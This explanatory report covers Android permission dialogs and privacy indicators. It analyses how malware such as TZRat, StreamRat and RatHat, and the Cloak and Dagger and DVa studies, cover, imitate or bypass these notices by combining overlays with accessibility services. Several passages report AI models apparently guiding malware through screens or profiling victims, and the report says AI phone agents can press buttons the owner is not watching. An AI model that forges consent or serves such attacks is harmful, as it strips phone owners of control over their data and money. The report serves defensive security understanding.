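# Protecting Android System Indicators and Permission Dialogs from Overlay and Accessibility Abuse

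## Windows, touches and permission prompts on Android

When an app asks for the camera, the microphone or the user's location, Android shows a permission dialog, where the user can allow or refuse access. While an app is using the camera or microphone, Android shows an indicator, a small icon or dot at the top of the screen. The dialog and the indicator both belong to the system UI, the parts of the screen that Android itself draws.

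These screens need protection because malware also uses the features that let legitimate apps draw on the same display and press the same buttons. An overlay is a window that one app draws on top of another app or a system screen, and it can cover or imitate a dialog. An accessibility service is an app, meant to help people with disabilities, that the user has authorised to read other apps' screens and act on them. It can press "Allow" without the user. Phone agents, which are AI systems that carry out tasks by reading and operating a phone's apps, raise the same problem because they also tap buttons on a screen that the owner may not be watching.

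### Isolated apps on a shared screen

Android treats each app as a separate user, with its own user ID and its own process, and the Linux kernel keeps apps apart, according to the Android Open Source Project's documentation in *Application Sandbox*. An app that tries to read another app's data, or to dial the phone without permission, fails because its user ID lacks the privilege. The sandbox covers everything that runs above the kernel, including the system's own apps, so an attacker generally has to compromise the kernel itself to break out. The compatibility rules for Android 9, in the Android Open Source Project's *UID and Process Isolation*, require every device to support this model.

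Android's sandbox separates apps' files and processes, but visible apps share the same screen and touch input. Google deliberately made overlays and accessibility services exceptions to app isolation. An overlay lets one app draw over another, while an accessibility service lets one app read and operate another, including its text fields. In *How Android's UI Security is Undermined by Accessibility*, Kalysch, Bove and Müller therefore regard the accessibility interface as a breach in an otherwise strong sandbox.

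### How Android stacks windows

An activity is a single screen of an app, such as an inbox or a settings page. Each activity draws in its own rectangular window, which usually fills the display. According to the Android Open Source Project's *SurfaceFlinger and WindowManager*, the system component WindowManager controls each window's position, stacking order and input, while another system component, SurfaceFlinger, combines the windows' images for the display. An app supplies the contents of its window, but WindowManager keeps the handle that determines where those contents appear.

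A window's place in the stack depends largely on its type. Android Developers' *LayoutParams*, Google's reference page for window settings, lists application windows, sub-windows attached to them, and system windows. Apps do not normally create system windows, except for the type they use for overlays. Android displays overlays above all activity windows but below critical system windows such as the status bar and the keyboard, and it may move, resize or hide overlays at any time. In the copy of Android's source code that e Foundation hosts, the status bar is above the keyboard, and the notification shade, the panel that the user pulls down from the top of the screen, is above both.

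Indicators sit in the status bar, above the layer that overlays can reach. The permission dialog, however, is an activity in the system app that manages permissions, as Zhou, Wu and colleagues (2024) point out in *Beyond the Surface*. Stacking order alone would therefore put it underneath any overlay on the screen. To prevent this, Android uses a special window flag that keeps other apps' overlays from appearing over the dialog. Zhou and colleagues date the flag to Android 10.

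### Which window receives a touch

In the Android Open Source Project code, the input dispatcher, which delivers touches, goes through the windows from front to back and picks the first one that accepts a touch at that point. When choosing, it skips "spy" windows, which can observe a touch without being its main recipient. A developer can mark a window as never receiving touches, and the dispatcher then checks the windows behind it. An app that tints the whole display at night needs this option because its window would otherwise catch every tap and make the phone unusable.

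The dispatcher ignores what a window looks like when it searches for the one that should receive a touch, so an opaque window that declines touches can show the user one thing while their finger presses something else underneath. In tapjacking, a malicious app uses this to trick the user into tapping a control they cannot see or have mistaken for another. Android Developers describes tapjacking as Android's equivalent of clickjacking on the web. It distinguishes full occlusion, where the overlay covers the control itself, from partial occlusion, where the overlay leaves the control visible but hides something around it. For example, the overlay might hide the text that explains what a button does. Since Android 12, the system has blocked many touches that pass through another app's window.

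Android also restricts the information an overlay can get about touches. *Cloak and Dagger*, a 2017 security study by Fratantonio, Qian and colleagues, describes the intended rule. If an overlay catches a tap, its app receives the exact location and the app below receives nothing. If the overlay lets the tap through, its app should receive no information about it. An overlay can request notice of touches outside its borders, but Android blanks the coordinates when the touch lands in a different app. Without this rule, an invisible overlay above the keyboard could record everything the user typed while the keyboard worked normally.

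### The permission to draw over other apps

An app needs the SYSTEM_ALERT_WINDOW permission to create overlays of this kind. The permission doesn't specify which apps the overlays may cover, so the app can draw over every other app.

Ordinary apps have good uses for overlays. Facebook Messenger shows incoming messages in a floating window, and YouTube can play a video while the user works in another app. Music players and weather apps draw floating widgets, and password managers and app lockers rely on overlays for some of their main functions. In 2017 Fratantonio and colleagues found that 454 of 4,455 top apps on the Google Play Store, about 10%, required the overlay permission. Zhou and colleagues cite a later survey in which 35.4% of the 500 most popular apps used overlays. The samples differ too much to show a trend, but in both, enough apps used the feature to explain why Google has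 not abolished it.

Since Android 6, users have generally had to turn on the permission by hand in a dedicated Settings menu. However, Fratantonio and colleagues found that Android granted it automatically to apps installed from the Play Store, so users might never learn that an app had it. The researchers believed Google had chosen this deliberately, to spare people a prompt for apps with hundreds of millions of users. Later Android versions removed this exception, and an app now has to declare the permission and ask the user to enable it in Settings.

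### Accessibility services

Without any special access, developers can make their own apps easier for people with disabilities to use, but an app that helps people use other apps needs an accessibility service. Rahman (2026) gives two examples in *Android 13's New Sideloading Restriction Makes it Harder for Malware to Abuse*. TalkBack, a screen reader, reads dialogs aloud to blind users. Switch Access lets people who cannot easily use a touchscreen choose "yes" or "no" by other means. Banning all accessibility services from permission prompts would leave some users unable to answer them.

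An accessibility service runs in the background and receives events such as clicks, changes of focus and new notifications. It can inspect the tree of text and controls on the current screen, click or scroll any control that supports the action, and press the Back, Home and Recents buttons. Android removes the contents of password fields from what it passes to the service, but Kalysch and colleagues still captured passwords, including the one for Android's lock screen. The service can also draw a special type of overlay, which Android Developers lists among the trusted windows that Android lets touches pass through.

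People without disabilities also depend on these services, often through password managers, which use them to fill in login forms. Fratantonio and colleagues surveyed 4,455 top apps in 2017 and found that only 24 used an accessibility service. None of the 24 was purely for people with disabilities; most were security tools such as password managers, antivirus apps and app lockers. The figures are old, and a count of popular apps is a poor measure of how many disabled people rely on a screen reader, but they do show that an app's use of the interface was weak evidence of its purpose.

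To enable a service, the user switches it on from the accessibility page in Settings and confirms a warning that the app will have "full control" of the device. The developer may add an explanation of the service's purpose, but, as Rahman notes, nothing guarantees that the app will keep to that purpose.

### One camera request from start to finish

Android Developers' *Request runtime permissions* explains how apps get permissions such as camera access. Suppose a user has just installed a video-calling app on a recent phone. The developer has declared in the app's manifest file that the app may need the camera. This declaration alone does not give the app access, although it did on Android 5.1 and earlier, where users saw no dialog at run time. When the user taps the button for a video call, the app checks whether it already has the permission. It does not, so it may first show its own screen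 explaining why it needs the camera. It then has Android request the permission from the user.

Android draws the dialog, and the app cannot change its wording or buttons. The text states what kind of access the app is requesting but gives no reason for it. Since Android 11, dialogs for the camera, microphone and location have included the option "Only this time", which gives the app access while it is on the screen and for a short period afterwards.

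The user taps a button, the input dispatcher delivers the touch to the dialog, and Android reports the result to the app. The result for each permission is either "granted" or "denied", with no record of who or what pressed the button. If the user refuses a permission twice, Android treats the refusal as permanent and stops showing the dialog for it. An ordinary grant lasts until the user withdraws it or, for apps built for Android 11 or later, until the app has gone unused for a few months.

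Now the app opens the camera, and the indicator comes into play. The Android Open Source Project's *Privacy indicators* describes the sequence on Android 12 and later:

1. The system checks that the app holds the permission and notes the use in a record called app ops.
2. The camera begins to supply data to the app.
3. The system UI picks up the new entry in app ops and checks that the app is not a system app and that the user has not switched the camera off for the whole phone.
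4. An icon appears at the top of the screen and then shrinks to a dot, which remains while the access is active. If the record gives no duration, the indicator stays for at least five seconds.
5. A user who opens Quick Settings, the panel of switches at the top of the screen, and taps the indicator sees which app is using the camera. The name remains available for up to 15 seconds after the access ends.

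Android 17 extends the system to location, with a minimum display time of ten seconds and a look-back period of 20.

The permission dialog appears when an app requests a permission, and the indicator appears when app ops records a use. Once the user has chosen a lasting grant, the app can open the camera later without asking again, so a single mistaken or forged "Allow" has a long effect. On those later occasions, the indicator may be the user's only sign that the app is using the camera. An app that reaches its goal without requesting a permission or having a use recorded triggers neither the dialog nor the indicator.

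### Three properties of a trustworthy notice

A person can rely on a dialog or an indicator only if it meets three conditions, any of which can fail on its own.

| Property | What it requires | How it can fail alone |
|---|---|---|
| Visibility | The notice appears when it should, and the user can see all of it. | An overlay hides the wording of a real permission dialog, and the user taps "Allow" without having read it. |
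| System origin | Android drew the notice, and no app did. | An app displays a perfect copy of a system dialog, which the user reads and answers in person. |
| User answer | The response comes from the user's own action. | An accessibility service presses "Allow" on a real dialog in plain view. |

A notice fails the visibility test if another window covers it or if an app avoids triggering it. An indicator must also stay visible for as long as the activity it reports continues. If the dot disappears while the camera is still running, the user may wrongly believe the camera is off.

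It is hard to tell by eye whether Android or an app drew something on the screen. Before Android had its own camera and microphone indicators, an independent developer released Access Dots, a harmless app that used an accessibility service to place small dots in the status bar, according to XDA Developers' *Access Dots brings iOS 14-style privacy dots to any device running Android*. Android Police's *Access Dots brings iOS 14's camera and mic indicators to Android* (2020) reported that the dots looked identical to those Apple had just announced for the iPhone, with orange for the microphone and green for the camera. Users who had chosen to install Access Dots knew where the dots came from, but someone who picked up the same phone without knowing about the app could not have told from the dots alone.

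The user-answer property applies most directly to dialogs, which require a decision. It also applies to indicators, because a user may respond to one by checking which app is responsible and withdrawing its permission, and that response must be the user's own. The property holds when a disabled person answers through Switch Access, because the service only carries out the person's choice. Android therefore cannot test for the property by checking whether a finger touched the screen.

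The properties are separate in principle, but an attacker can use a failure in one to conceal a failure in another. Fratantonio and colleagues argued that an app with only the overlay permission can change what the user sees but cannot tell how the user reacts, so its fake display soon stops making sense. An app with only an accessibility service can press buttons, but the user sees the screen respond. An app with both can press a button and cover the result. In their survey, 17 of the 24 popular apps with an accessibility service also required the overlay permission.

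## How malware hides, imitates or avoids a system notice

Malware can defeat a system notice by covering it with another window, showing the user a fake notice, or achieving the same result without triggering a notice from Android. Criminals often combine these methods, and a defence that stops one may not stop the others.

| Method | What the user sees | Property that fails | What a defence has to do |
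|---|---|---|---|
| Covering | Another window in place of all or part of a real notice | Visibility | Keep other apps' windows off the notice |
| Imitation | A screen that looks like Android's but comes from an app | System origin | Give the user a way to tell Android's screens from an app's |
| Avoidance | Nothing, because Android has raised no notice | Visibility | Tie the notice to the sensitive activity, whatever route leads to it |

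Malware can keep users from seeing a system notice by covering it or avoiding it. Android can counter covering by removing the window on top or refusing taps that pass through it, but these defenses don't help when the notice never appears. Imitation can succeed even when every real notice works correctly. For example, the flag that keeps overlays off Android's permission dialog has no effect on a copy of the dialog that an app draws in its own window.

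None of these methods presses a button, so if malware only covers a permission dialog, the dialog stays open until it gets a response. In the recent cases with the fullest evidence, malware uses an accessibility service to change settings while an overlay hides the screen. Fratantonio and colleagues described this combination in 2017.

### TZRat

TZRat, a remote access trojan (malware that lets an operator control a phone remotely), uses all three methods. ESET, the security company that discovered it, published its findings in *Silent takeover*, by Lukas Stefanko, on 1 December 2026.

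ESET first received a sample of TZRat on 22 September 2026. It detected another variant on devices in Romania on 26 September and 3 October, and in the United Arab Emirates on 27 September. The malware posed as the Chrome browser. It has never been on Google Play, and Google Play Protect, Android's built-in malware scanner, blocks the known versions. The detections show that criminals had used TZRat, but they don't measure how many phones it reached.

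When the user opens the fake browser, it displays a request to enable its accessibility service. If the user agrees, TZRat shows an image of Chrome loading while it changes the phone's settings underneath. It then opens a Romanian website for buying cryptocurrency, in English. The user was waiting for a browser to start, so when a web page appears, they may not suspect that anything else happened.

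The loading screen breaks visibility because it hides real Settings pages. It also imitates an app, Chrome, rather than Android, so it does not break system origin. Two of TZRat's other overlays, a fake update and a fake low-battery warning, do break system origin because they resemble messages from the phone itself. Zorz (2026) reports in *TZRat Android malware turns on developer mode to spy on screens* that TZRat shows the fake update screen while giving itself developer access to the phone. That screen hides the real prompts and also imitates a system message, which gives the user a reason to leave the phone alone.

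TZRat navigates Android's menus partly by their wording, so its developers had to prepare it for phones set to many different languages. ESET counted 38 languages in its list of settings-menu phrases and 39 in which it can display its accessibility request. For other tasks, including handling permission dialogs, preventing removal and resetting accessibility settings, it handles more than 80 language variations. Zorz says it also supports 12 versions of the Android interface. These counts describe what the developers prepared for, while ESET found the malware in only two countries.

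If TZRat reaches a screen it cannot get past, it sends the details to its server and acts on the reply. The operators can supply new instructions during an attack, so rewording or rearranging a system screen is a weak defence.

### Streaming the screen without a prompt or icon

Android apps normally record the screen through an interface called MediaProjection. Android then asks the user for consent and typically shows a screen-sharing indicator during recording, as droid.tools explains in its account of the trojan StreamRat. ESET found that another trojan, TZRat, could stream the screen to its operators without showing the consent dialog or the indicator.

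TZRat captures the screen through Android Debug Bridge (ADB), a tool developers use to control a phone from a computer, and scrcpy, a legitimate open-source program that mirrors a phone's display. Zorz explains that scrcpy runs with developer-level access, so it bypasses the capture route for apps, which includes the screen-capture dialog and icon. Android therefore never displays them, and TZRat does not need to cover them.

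To protect developer access, Android requires anyone pairing a phone with a computer wirelessly to find the right menu, approve a prompt and type a six-digit code from the phone into the computer. This is a reasonable test of whether someone is holding the phone and wants the connection, as long as only a person can read the code. TZRat's accessibility service can read the code and complete every other step, and the malware uses it to pair the phone with itself.

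TZRat thus avoids the screen-capture prompt by first forging the user's consent to a different prompt. That prompt covers developer access in general, and a fake update screen hides it from the user. After that, the operators can stream the screen without triggering another prompt. Google could prevent accessibility services from completing the pairing step, or it could make Android show the capture icon whenever any program, including a developer tool, records the display. The icon would expose the stream even on a phone that TZRat had already paired, provided that developer access did not also let the malware turn the icon off.

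ESET's finding applies only to the screen stream, and only when the pairing succeeds. If the pairing fails, TZRat uses the standard capture route, where Android shows its usual notices and the malware has to deal with them in some other way. TZRat can also take photographs and record sound, but the finding does not show that the camera and microphone dots stay off when it does.

The weakness in pairing matters more than any one trojan because so many families use it. ESET lists ToxicPanda 2.0, THost9, RedHook and RatHat among the malware that paired phones with themselves before TZRat appeared. RatHat also streamed the screen, but its streaming tool does not work on Android 14 or later, while TZRat's does. The Hacker News' *New TZRat Android Malware Silently Hijacks Phones and Streams Victims' Screens* (2026) names other families that abuse ADB, including ArcticRAT.

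Some malware can learn much of what is on the screen without recording it, which avoids Android's screen-capture prompt. ThreatFabric's *Uncovering StreamRat* (2026) describes a banking trojan that posed as a free TV-streaming service in advertisements that reached about 570,000 people, whom ThreatFabric calls potential victims. StreamRat captures images of the screen through MediaProjection, which the prompt covers, but it also collects the tree of text and controls that Android supplies to accessibility services. An operator can often tell from the tree which app is open, what it displays and where its buttons are.

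### When the user says no

If a user turns off TZRat's accessibility service in Settings, the malware can use its developer access to turn the service back on, according to both Zorz and ThreatRoundup's *TZRat Pairs Your Phone With Itself, Then Streams Your Screen* (2026). TZRat also takes device administrator rights, which make an app harder to remove, and presses "Cancel" when the user tries to uninstall it.

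The user refused on a real, plainly visible system screen, and Android carried out the refusal, but the malware then reversed it. The user-answer property therefore fails in a way that no dialog would reveal. Rules about which apps may obtain accessibility access don't help at this stage, because TZRat no longer needs the user's permission to keep that access.

Wireless debugging allows developer access to a phone over a network. According to Stefanko, quoted in The Hacker News, TZRat keeps the debugging connection available even after the victim switches the feature off or restarts the phone. A user could therefore see that wireless debugging is off on the genuine Settings page and wrongly conclude that nobody has developer access.

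The pairing leaves a trace in the wireless debugging settings, where TZRat appears in the list of paired devices as a computer that the owner never connected. ThreatRoundup advises owners who find such an entry to remove it, switch off developer options and run a Play Protect scan. This evidence is useful only to someone who already knows where to look, and most phone owners have no reason to open the developer menu.

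### What ESET knows about the operators

ESET's account of TZRat's functions is the firmest part of its report, because it comes from examining the malware itself. ESET is less certain about who is behind TZRat. Chinese text in the code and in the panel operators use to control infected phones led ESET to attribute the malware, with medium confidence, to a Chinese-speaking group. Some of that text refers to Tianze Technology, a real company, but ESET thinks the operators may have borrowed the name to look respectable.

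TZRat may also be linked to DarkSword, a set of tools for breaking into iPhones. An internet address tied to one of TZRat's server domains hosted a DarkSword control panel in July and August 2026. But unrelated criminals can use the same server, and ESET found no solid proof of a connection.

ESET suspects that an AI model writes the replies when TZRat gets stuck on an unfamiliar screen, but has no evidence for this. The Hacker News points out that a human operator may be sending them. A model could guide many phones at once, allowing a larger attack, but the phone's owner would see the same thing in either case.

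ESET had not established how TZRat reached its victims either. Steele (2026), in *New Android malware uses fake low-battery warnings to steal financial data*, lists third-party app stores, websites that offer installation files, and phishing. These routes are plausible for malware that was never on Google Play, but ESET's statement is more reliable.

### The short-drama trojan in Taiwan

On 26 November 2026, Taiwan's Criminal Investigation Bureau announced that it had found a trojan on the phones of some victims of online banking theft. The anoni.net community summarises the announcement in *An Android trojan in fake short-drama apps and online banking theft* (2026). The criminals had disguised the malware as an app for watching short dramas and spread it outside the official app stores.

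The fake app displays a false "Google Play update" screen and asks to set up a VPN connection, which routes the phone's internet traffic through another service. It then installs a second app that has no icon. Tutorial screens repeatedly urge the user to turn on accessibility access. If the user does so, the trojan covers the display and gives itself further permissions. *裝「假黃果短劇App」中招！上百人網銀遭盜轉千萬* (張, 2026), a press report on the police briefing, reports 12 kinds of permission, including access to text messages, the camera and the microphone.

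The update screen imitates a system notice, and the later overlay covers what is on the screen. The VPN request may help the malware avoid a warning altogether. The police believe the criminals use it to block the checks made by the phone's built-in protection, so that those checks can't trigger a warning. The summary of the announcement gives no test results to support this explanation.

The tutorial screens are harder to classify. They direct the user to the real accessibility page, where Android displays its warning about "full control" and the user turns on the switch themselves. The notice is visible, it comes from the system and the user answers it, so all three properties hold. The user still makes the wrong choice because the fake app has given them a false reason to, and protecting the notice from interference doesn't correct that false belief. Android's restricted settings take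 a different approach by blocking accessibility access for certain sideloaded apps until the user lifts the block.

Between September and 21 November, the police's anti-fraud hotline received more than 100 reports of unexplained transfers, with losses of more than NT$17.42 million. udn科技玩家's *18家銀行用戶遭盜轉1742萬原因曝光！竟是下載追劇APP被植入惡意程式* (2026) reports that the thefts affected customers of 18 banks, one securities firm and three electronic payment companies.

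The police did not trace all of these losses to the trojan, and they examined only some of the victims' phones. In other cases, someone had logged in to the account from an unknown device, which a thief with a stolen password can do without controlling the victim's phone. In *假追劇APP藏盜轉網銀惡意程式 避免帳戶遭入侵方法一次看*, 洪 (2026) reported for Taiwan's public broadcaster that some of the victims had installed the fake app, and that the police judged that the criminals had used it to take the money. Some headlines went further and attributed the whole total to the app. The NT$17.42 million is therefore an upper limit on what this trojan stole in the reported cases, and the true amount could be much smaller.

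Some victims said that money had left their accounts between late evening and early morning, and that they had received no one-time codes during that time. The trojan can read and delete text messages, which would explain the missing codes, but according to the anoni.net summary, the police did not say whether the two were connected.

### Is a black screen hidden or false?

TZRat's overlays include a plain black screen. *ArcticRAT Android Malware Hides Banking Data Theft* (Laurente-Ticong, 13 November 2026) also associates a black screen with ArcticRAT, but the evidence for it is weaker than for TZRat's. Zimperium, which analysed ArcticRAT, lists fake lock screens, abuse of ADB and HVNC (a form of hidden remote control) in the short description on its *Threat Intelligence* page, but does not mention a black screen.

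A blank display would help ArcticRAT's operators keep a victim from noticing a live remote-control session and intervening. Capstone Technologies Group's *ArcticRAT Cybercrime Gang Uses AI to Profile Victims' Finances* reports that early versions targeted users of 11 cryptocurrency apps. Version 2.0 lets the operators control a phone live and use xAI's Grok model to search stolen messages for the most lucrative victims.

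Android malware has been able to display black overlays since at least 2023, when Trend Micro analysed the MMRat trojan and found a command to show or hide a "black mask". More recently, Zimperium's *Return of ClayRat* listed a full-screen black overlay among several overlays that the ClayRat spyware can display, for purposes ranging from hiding activity to stealing PINs.

Such a screen could be called a cover, because it has no text and copies no dialog, or an imitation, because a black display usually means that the phone is asleep and can mislead the user into thinking so. Reports on TZRat describe it differently. Steele writes that it is "faking a blank screen", which implies pretence, while ESET mentions "just a black screen", which describes only what the malware draws.

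A black window that malware places over a system notice, such as an Android permission dialog, always hides the notice and also deceives some users. A user who thinks the phone is asleep has mistaken the malware's window for the phone's normal behaviour, while a user who thinks the display is broken has not. Even when the user is deceived, the malware has not forged a notice, because Android does not draw one to announce that the display is off.

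A fake lock screen copies a screen that Android itself draws, and it can trick the user into entering a PIN even if there is nothing underneath to hide. It breaks system origin whether or not it also breaks visibility.

The classification matters because different tactics need different defenses. If Google gave genuine system screens a mark that no app could reproduce, an attentive user might notice that a fake lock screen or update lacked it. The mark would not help with a black screen, since a sleeping phone would not display it either. Keeping the black window from covering the notice does help. An ordinary overlay sits below the status bar, so the clock and any indicator should remain visible, and a clock on an otherwise black screen is a reason for suspicion.

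A full-screen cover can also prevent the user from responding through the touchscreen. Taiwan's police advise people to disconnect their phone from the network immediately, by turning it off or using airplane mode, if it starts operating by itself or an unfamiliar screen covers the display. If the screen no longer responds, they recommend removing the SIM card and cutting power to the Wi-Fi router, neither of which requires the touchscreen.

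## How accessibility services answer permission prompts

When malware uses an accessibility service to press "Allow" in a permission dialog, Android records that the user granted the permission, although no person decided to grant it.

### Why a pressed button does not prove consent

The problem follows from four premises:

1. A permission dialog protects the user only if the answer is the user's own decision.
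2. Android records which button received a press, but not who decided to press it.
3. An accessibility service can press the buttons in a permission dialog.
4. The service's developer determines what it presses, and Android does not check those presses against what the user wants.

If all four conditions hold, a record that a permission was granted is not evidence that a person approved it. Plainer wording in the dialog would not help, because the service can press "Allow" without anyone reading it.

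Enabling an accessibility service and accepting the warning about "full control" is a poor substitute for answering each permission prompt. Someone who answers prompts through Switch Access does consent, but when malware answers them, its developer makes the choice. Android asks about the camera, microphone and location separately because agreeing to one doesn't imply agreeing to the others, and users often give the service its single approval because of a false explanation.

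Since premise 1 only describes what a dialog is for, a defence has to make one of the other three false. Android could do this for premise 2 by recording whether each press came from the touchscreen or from an accessibility service. It has the information to do so, since Fratantonio and colleagues found in 2017 that Android already processed the two kinds of press differently. But people using Switch Access also answer through a service, so this record would not show whether the user chose the answer.

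Removing premise 3 is more effective, because if permission dialogs refused every press from an accessibility service, Android would never accept a forged answer. However, Android would have to exempt the services that disabled people need, and malware developers would then try to qualify for the exemption. Restricted settings address premise 4 instead, by limiting which apps can become accessibility services.

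An app can also ask for an action that no accessibility service can perform. According to *DVa* (Xu, Yao et al., 2024), a study of accessibility malware, the cryptocurrency app Coinbase displays a screen that accessibility services cannot operate and tells the user to shake the phone to approve an untrusted service. Some disabled people cannot shake a phone, so this test excludes some of the people accessibility services are meant to help.

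A PIN is weaker evidence that a person is present. Fratantonio and colleagues found that an accessibility service could work out the lock-screen PIN from the buttons the user pressed and later enter it without the user.

### Cloak and Dagger

By 2015, malware was already using accessibility services to press "Install", but victims could see it happening on screen. *Cloak and Dagger* (Fratantonio et al.) showed how an app could do this without the user seeing it.

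To keep a user deceived throughout an attack, an app has to change what the screen shows, read what is really on it, detect the user's taps and produce taps of its own. An overlay changes what the screen shows, and an accessibility service provides the other three abilities. The service also lets the app detect when to update the overlay. An overlay could help the app get accessibility access in the first place by disguising the screens on which the user grants it.

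Android already had a check against tapjacking. When a tap passed through an overlay, Android marked it as obscured, and the button underneath could ignore it. The researchers tested the check on a Nexus 5 phone running Android 6.0.1 and found that it failed in different ways on different screens:

- **Enabling an accessibility service.** The check covered only the spot that the user tapped. An overlay could hide the warning and leave the "OK" button exposed.
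- **Granting individual permissions.** Android never marked a press from an accessibility service as obscured, so a service could switch on every permission while an overlay filled the screen.
- **Installing an app or making it a device administrator.** The buttons did not use the check at all.

The failure on the permission switches is the clearest example of forged consent. Google designed the check to protect people who could not see what they were tapping, but Android did not apply it when an accessibility service did the tapping.

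The researchers proposed letting developers mark a control as security-sensitive. Android would keep overlays off the screen while that control was in use, ignore input to the control if something had covered it in the past few seconds, and refuse presses from accessibility services. Password managers could still fill in marked text fields. The proposal would remove premise 3 only for controls that developers remembered to mark. The researchers also suggested giving full access to apps signed as part of the system, which would exclude assistive apps from independent developers.

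As a quicker measure, the researchers suggested that Google manually review every Play Store app that requests both permissions. They thought this was feasible because few of the top apps in their survey requested both. The Play Store approved their test app within hours, although it requested both permissions and could download and run further code.

### The test with 20 participants

Fratantonio and colleagues recruited 20 people at their research institution, including doctoral students and administrative staff, to test whether users would notice the attack. They described the study to participants as a test of whether a new security mechanism had noticeable effects. Each participant used a tutorial app twice on a phone the researchers supplied, once with the attack and once without it, in random order.

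During the attack, the participant's taps on the apparent tutorial enabled the accessibility service. The app then played a video while the service, hidden behind the video, installed a second app and granted it every permission. In another pair of runs, participants logged in to Facebook with a test account, and the malicious app stole the password in one of the two.

None of the 20 participants suspected an attack. Five reported differences in the tutorial's picture, sound or length, but their reports did not match the runs in which the attack took place. Two saw glitches during the Facebook login, which came from bugs in the researchers' software. The researchers then told everyone that the app was malicious and let them explore the phone, but nobody worked out what had happened. One participant found the second app in the list of device administrators and mistook it for part of the system.

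Only two of them could explain the overlay permission, only five could correctly describe an accessibility service, and none could do both.

The sample is too small to give a precise rate. If one user in seven would notice such an attack, there would still be about a 5% chance that nobody in a group of 20 would. The participants were also using a borrowed phone and may have looked at it less critically than at their own. But the researchers had asked them to look for differences and had given them a clean run for comparison, advantages that real victims don't have. The test is good evidence that a person watching the screen cannot be relied on to catch forged consent.

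### What later Android versions closed

In June 2017, the researchers' website listed seven attacks, all of which worked on Android 5.1.1, 6.0.1 and 7.1.2. According to Help Net Security's *New class of attacks affects all Android versions*, Google declined to fix the accessibility issue because it considered the feature to be working as intended. Google said it had updated Play Protect to block apps that used these attacks and had built new protections into Android 8, then known as Android O.

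The paper soon led Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, to find an overlay attack that did not need the overlay permission and could lure users into enabling an accessibility service. The attack misused toasts, the short pop-up messages that apps use to report that something has happened. The flaw affected Android versions before 8.0, and Cyber Defense Magazine reported that Google had fixed it.

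| Finding from 2017 | Later change | Position in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Play Store apps received the overlay permission automatically | Android ended the automatic grant | Closed |
| An overlay could hide the words of a sensitive prompt while the user tapped its button | Android 10 began keeping other apps' overlays off permission dialogs, and Android 12 began blocking many touches that pass through another app's window | Much harder with an ordinary overlay |
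| An accessibility service could read one-time codes from other apps | Android 14 lets developers hide chosen parts of an app from services that Google has not vetted | Depends on each app's developer |
| An accessibility service could change settings and grant permissions without the user | No general block | Open |

Google has mostly blocked overlay attacks, but the protection that hides one-time codes from untrusted accessibility services works only in apps whose developers adopt it. When Xu and colleagues tested 11 leading authenticator apps on Android 14, only 2FAS and Dashlane withheld their codes from such a service.

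### What DVa found in 9,850 malware samples

Fratantonio and colleagues showed what an accessibility service could do, and Xu and colleagues set out to measure how criminals use one. This is difficult because many trojans stay inactive until they find a particular banking app on the phone, then download the code to attack it. Someone who examines only the installation file may never see that code.

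Their system, DVa, makes the malware reveal its targets. It works in four steps:

1. DVa runs the malware on a test phone and intercepts its questions about which apps the phone has. The answers describe a phone with about 37,000 popular apps.
2. It sends the malware imitation accessibility events, as if the user had just opened each of those apps.
3. It collects any code that the malware loads in response. It then uses symbolic execution, a way of working out which conditions lead a program to which actions, to match each harmful routine to its target.
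4. It opens the system screens that a user would need to remove the malware, and records how the accessibility service responds.

The researchers tested DVa on 20 samples they had also analysed by hand. It found 206 of 220 targeted apps and all 55 instances of the malware trying to stay on the phone.

DVa analyzed 9,850 samples collected between August and December 2022, each of which declared an accessibility service and had been flagged by at least five antivirus engines. It found that 4,291 of them attacked at least one of 215 apps, 159 of which were banking apps. On average, a sample contained 13.9 abuse routines for each app it targeted, such as stealing a password, deleting a bank's notification or making a transfer.

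DVa found no targets for the other 5,559 samples. Of these, 4,614 could no longer reach their control servers, so their targets remain unknown. The researchers examined ten of the remaining 945, and six were ordinary utilities, such as file managers, that used an accessibility service for convenience. The collection therefore includes some apps that were not attacking anyone. Its percentages are shares of samples, not of infected phones.

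Xu and colleagues also tested whether a newer Android version would stop the malware. They took 14 samples built for Android 13 and counted 42 instances of malicious behaviour on Android 9 and 28 on Android 13. Faults in their own files kept four samples from installing, which accounts for the drop; the other ten did everything on Android 13 that they had done on Android 9. Play Protect, which Google had offered as part of its answer to *Cloak and Dagger*, initially blocked eight of the ten, but it let all eight through after the researchers made a trivial change to the files. The researchers assumed that the user had already granted accessibility access, so their test does not measure how well restricted settings prevent that grant.

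### How malware obstructs its own removal

A user who discovers the malware usually tries to remove it through the same screen that the accessibility service can operate. DVa found six ways malware used that access to stay on the phone.

| Method | Share of the 9,850 samples |
|---|---|
| Stop the user from withdrawing accessibility access | 92% |
| Stop the user from looking up or uninstalling the app | 92% |
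| Disable protection such as Google Play Protect | 89% |
| Gain further privileges | 49% |
| Uninstall other apps | 42% |
| Stop the user from turning off or restarting the phone | 19% |

Malware uses simple methods to keep the user out of a menu. When the user opens the settings page for the malware, the accessibility service presses Back or Home. The user sees the genuine page, but it closes before they can use it. Xu and colleagues think that fewer samples interfere with the power menu because doing so would alert the user.

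A rule that only stopped accessibility services from pressing sensitive buttons would not prevent an untrusted service from using Back or Home to leave the removal page. Those actions don't grant permissions, and screen readers and switch devices need them for ordinary navigation. To protect the removal page, Android would also have to stop untrusted services from navigating away from it.

DoubleLocker, a family of ransomware (malware that demands payment to release a device), used accessibility access to make itself the phone's default home app. Whenever the user pressed Home to escape the ransom demand, Android opened the malware again. DVa found 131 samples that made themselves the default home app this way.

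Other malware blocks the user's taps. PromptSpy, a trojan that ESET analysed, places invisible overlays over parts of the screen to interfere with uninstalling, according to ESET's news site, WeLiveSecurity. SecurityBrief UK reports that ESET advised victims to restart in Safe Mode, where Android does not run user-installed apps, so the malware cannot respond when the user opens the uninstall page. However, 19% of the samples in the DVa study blocked the power menu, which is the usual way to restart a phone.

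The same weakness would affect a stop control, a button or gesture that lets the user end an AI agent's task. If another app's accessibility service can cover the control or navigate away from its screen, the user may be unable to stop the agent even though the control works.

### RatHat and taps chosen by an AI model

RatHat, a banking trojan that Zimperium made public on 16 September 2026, obtains accessibility access by telling the user that a network restriction makes it necessary. Once the user agrees, RatHat grants itself further permissions, including access to the screen, camera and microphone, while the user sees only windows switching rapidly for a few seconds (Antipov, 2026, *Google Gemini помог хакерам создать универсальный банковский троян*, reporting on an analysis by the security company F6).

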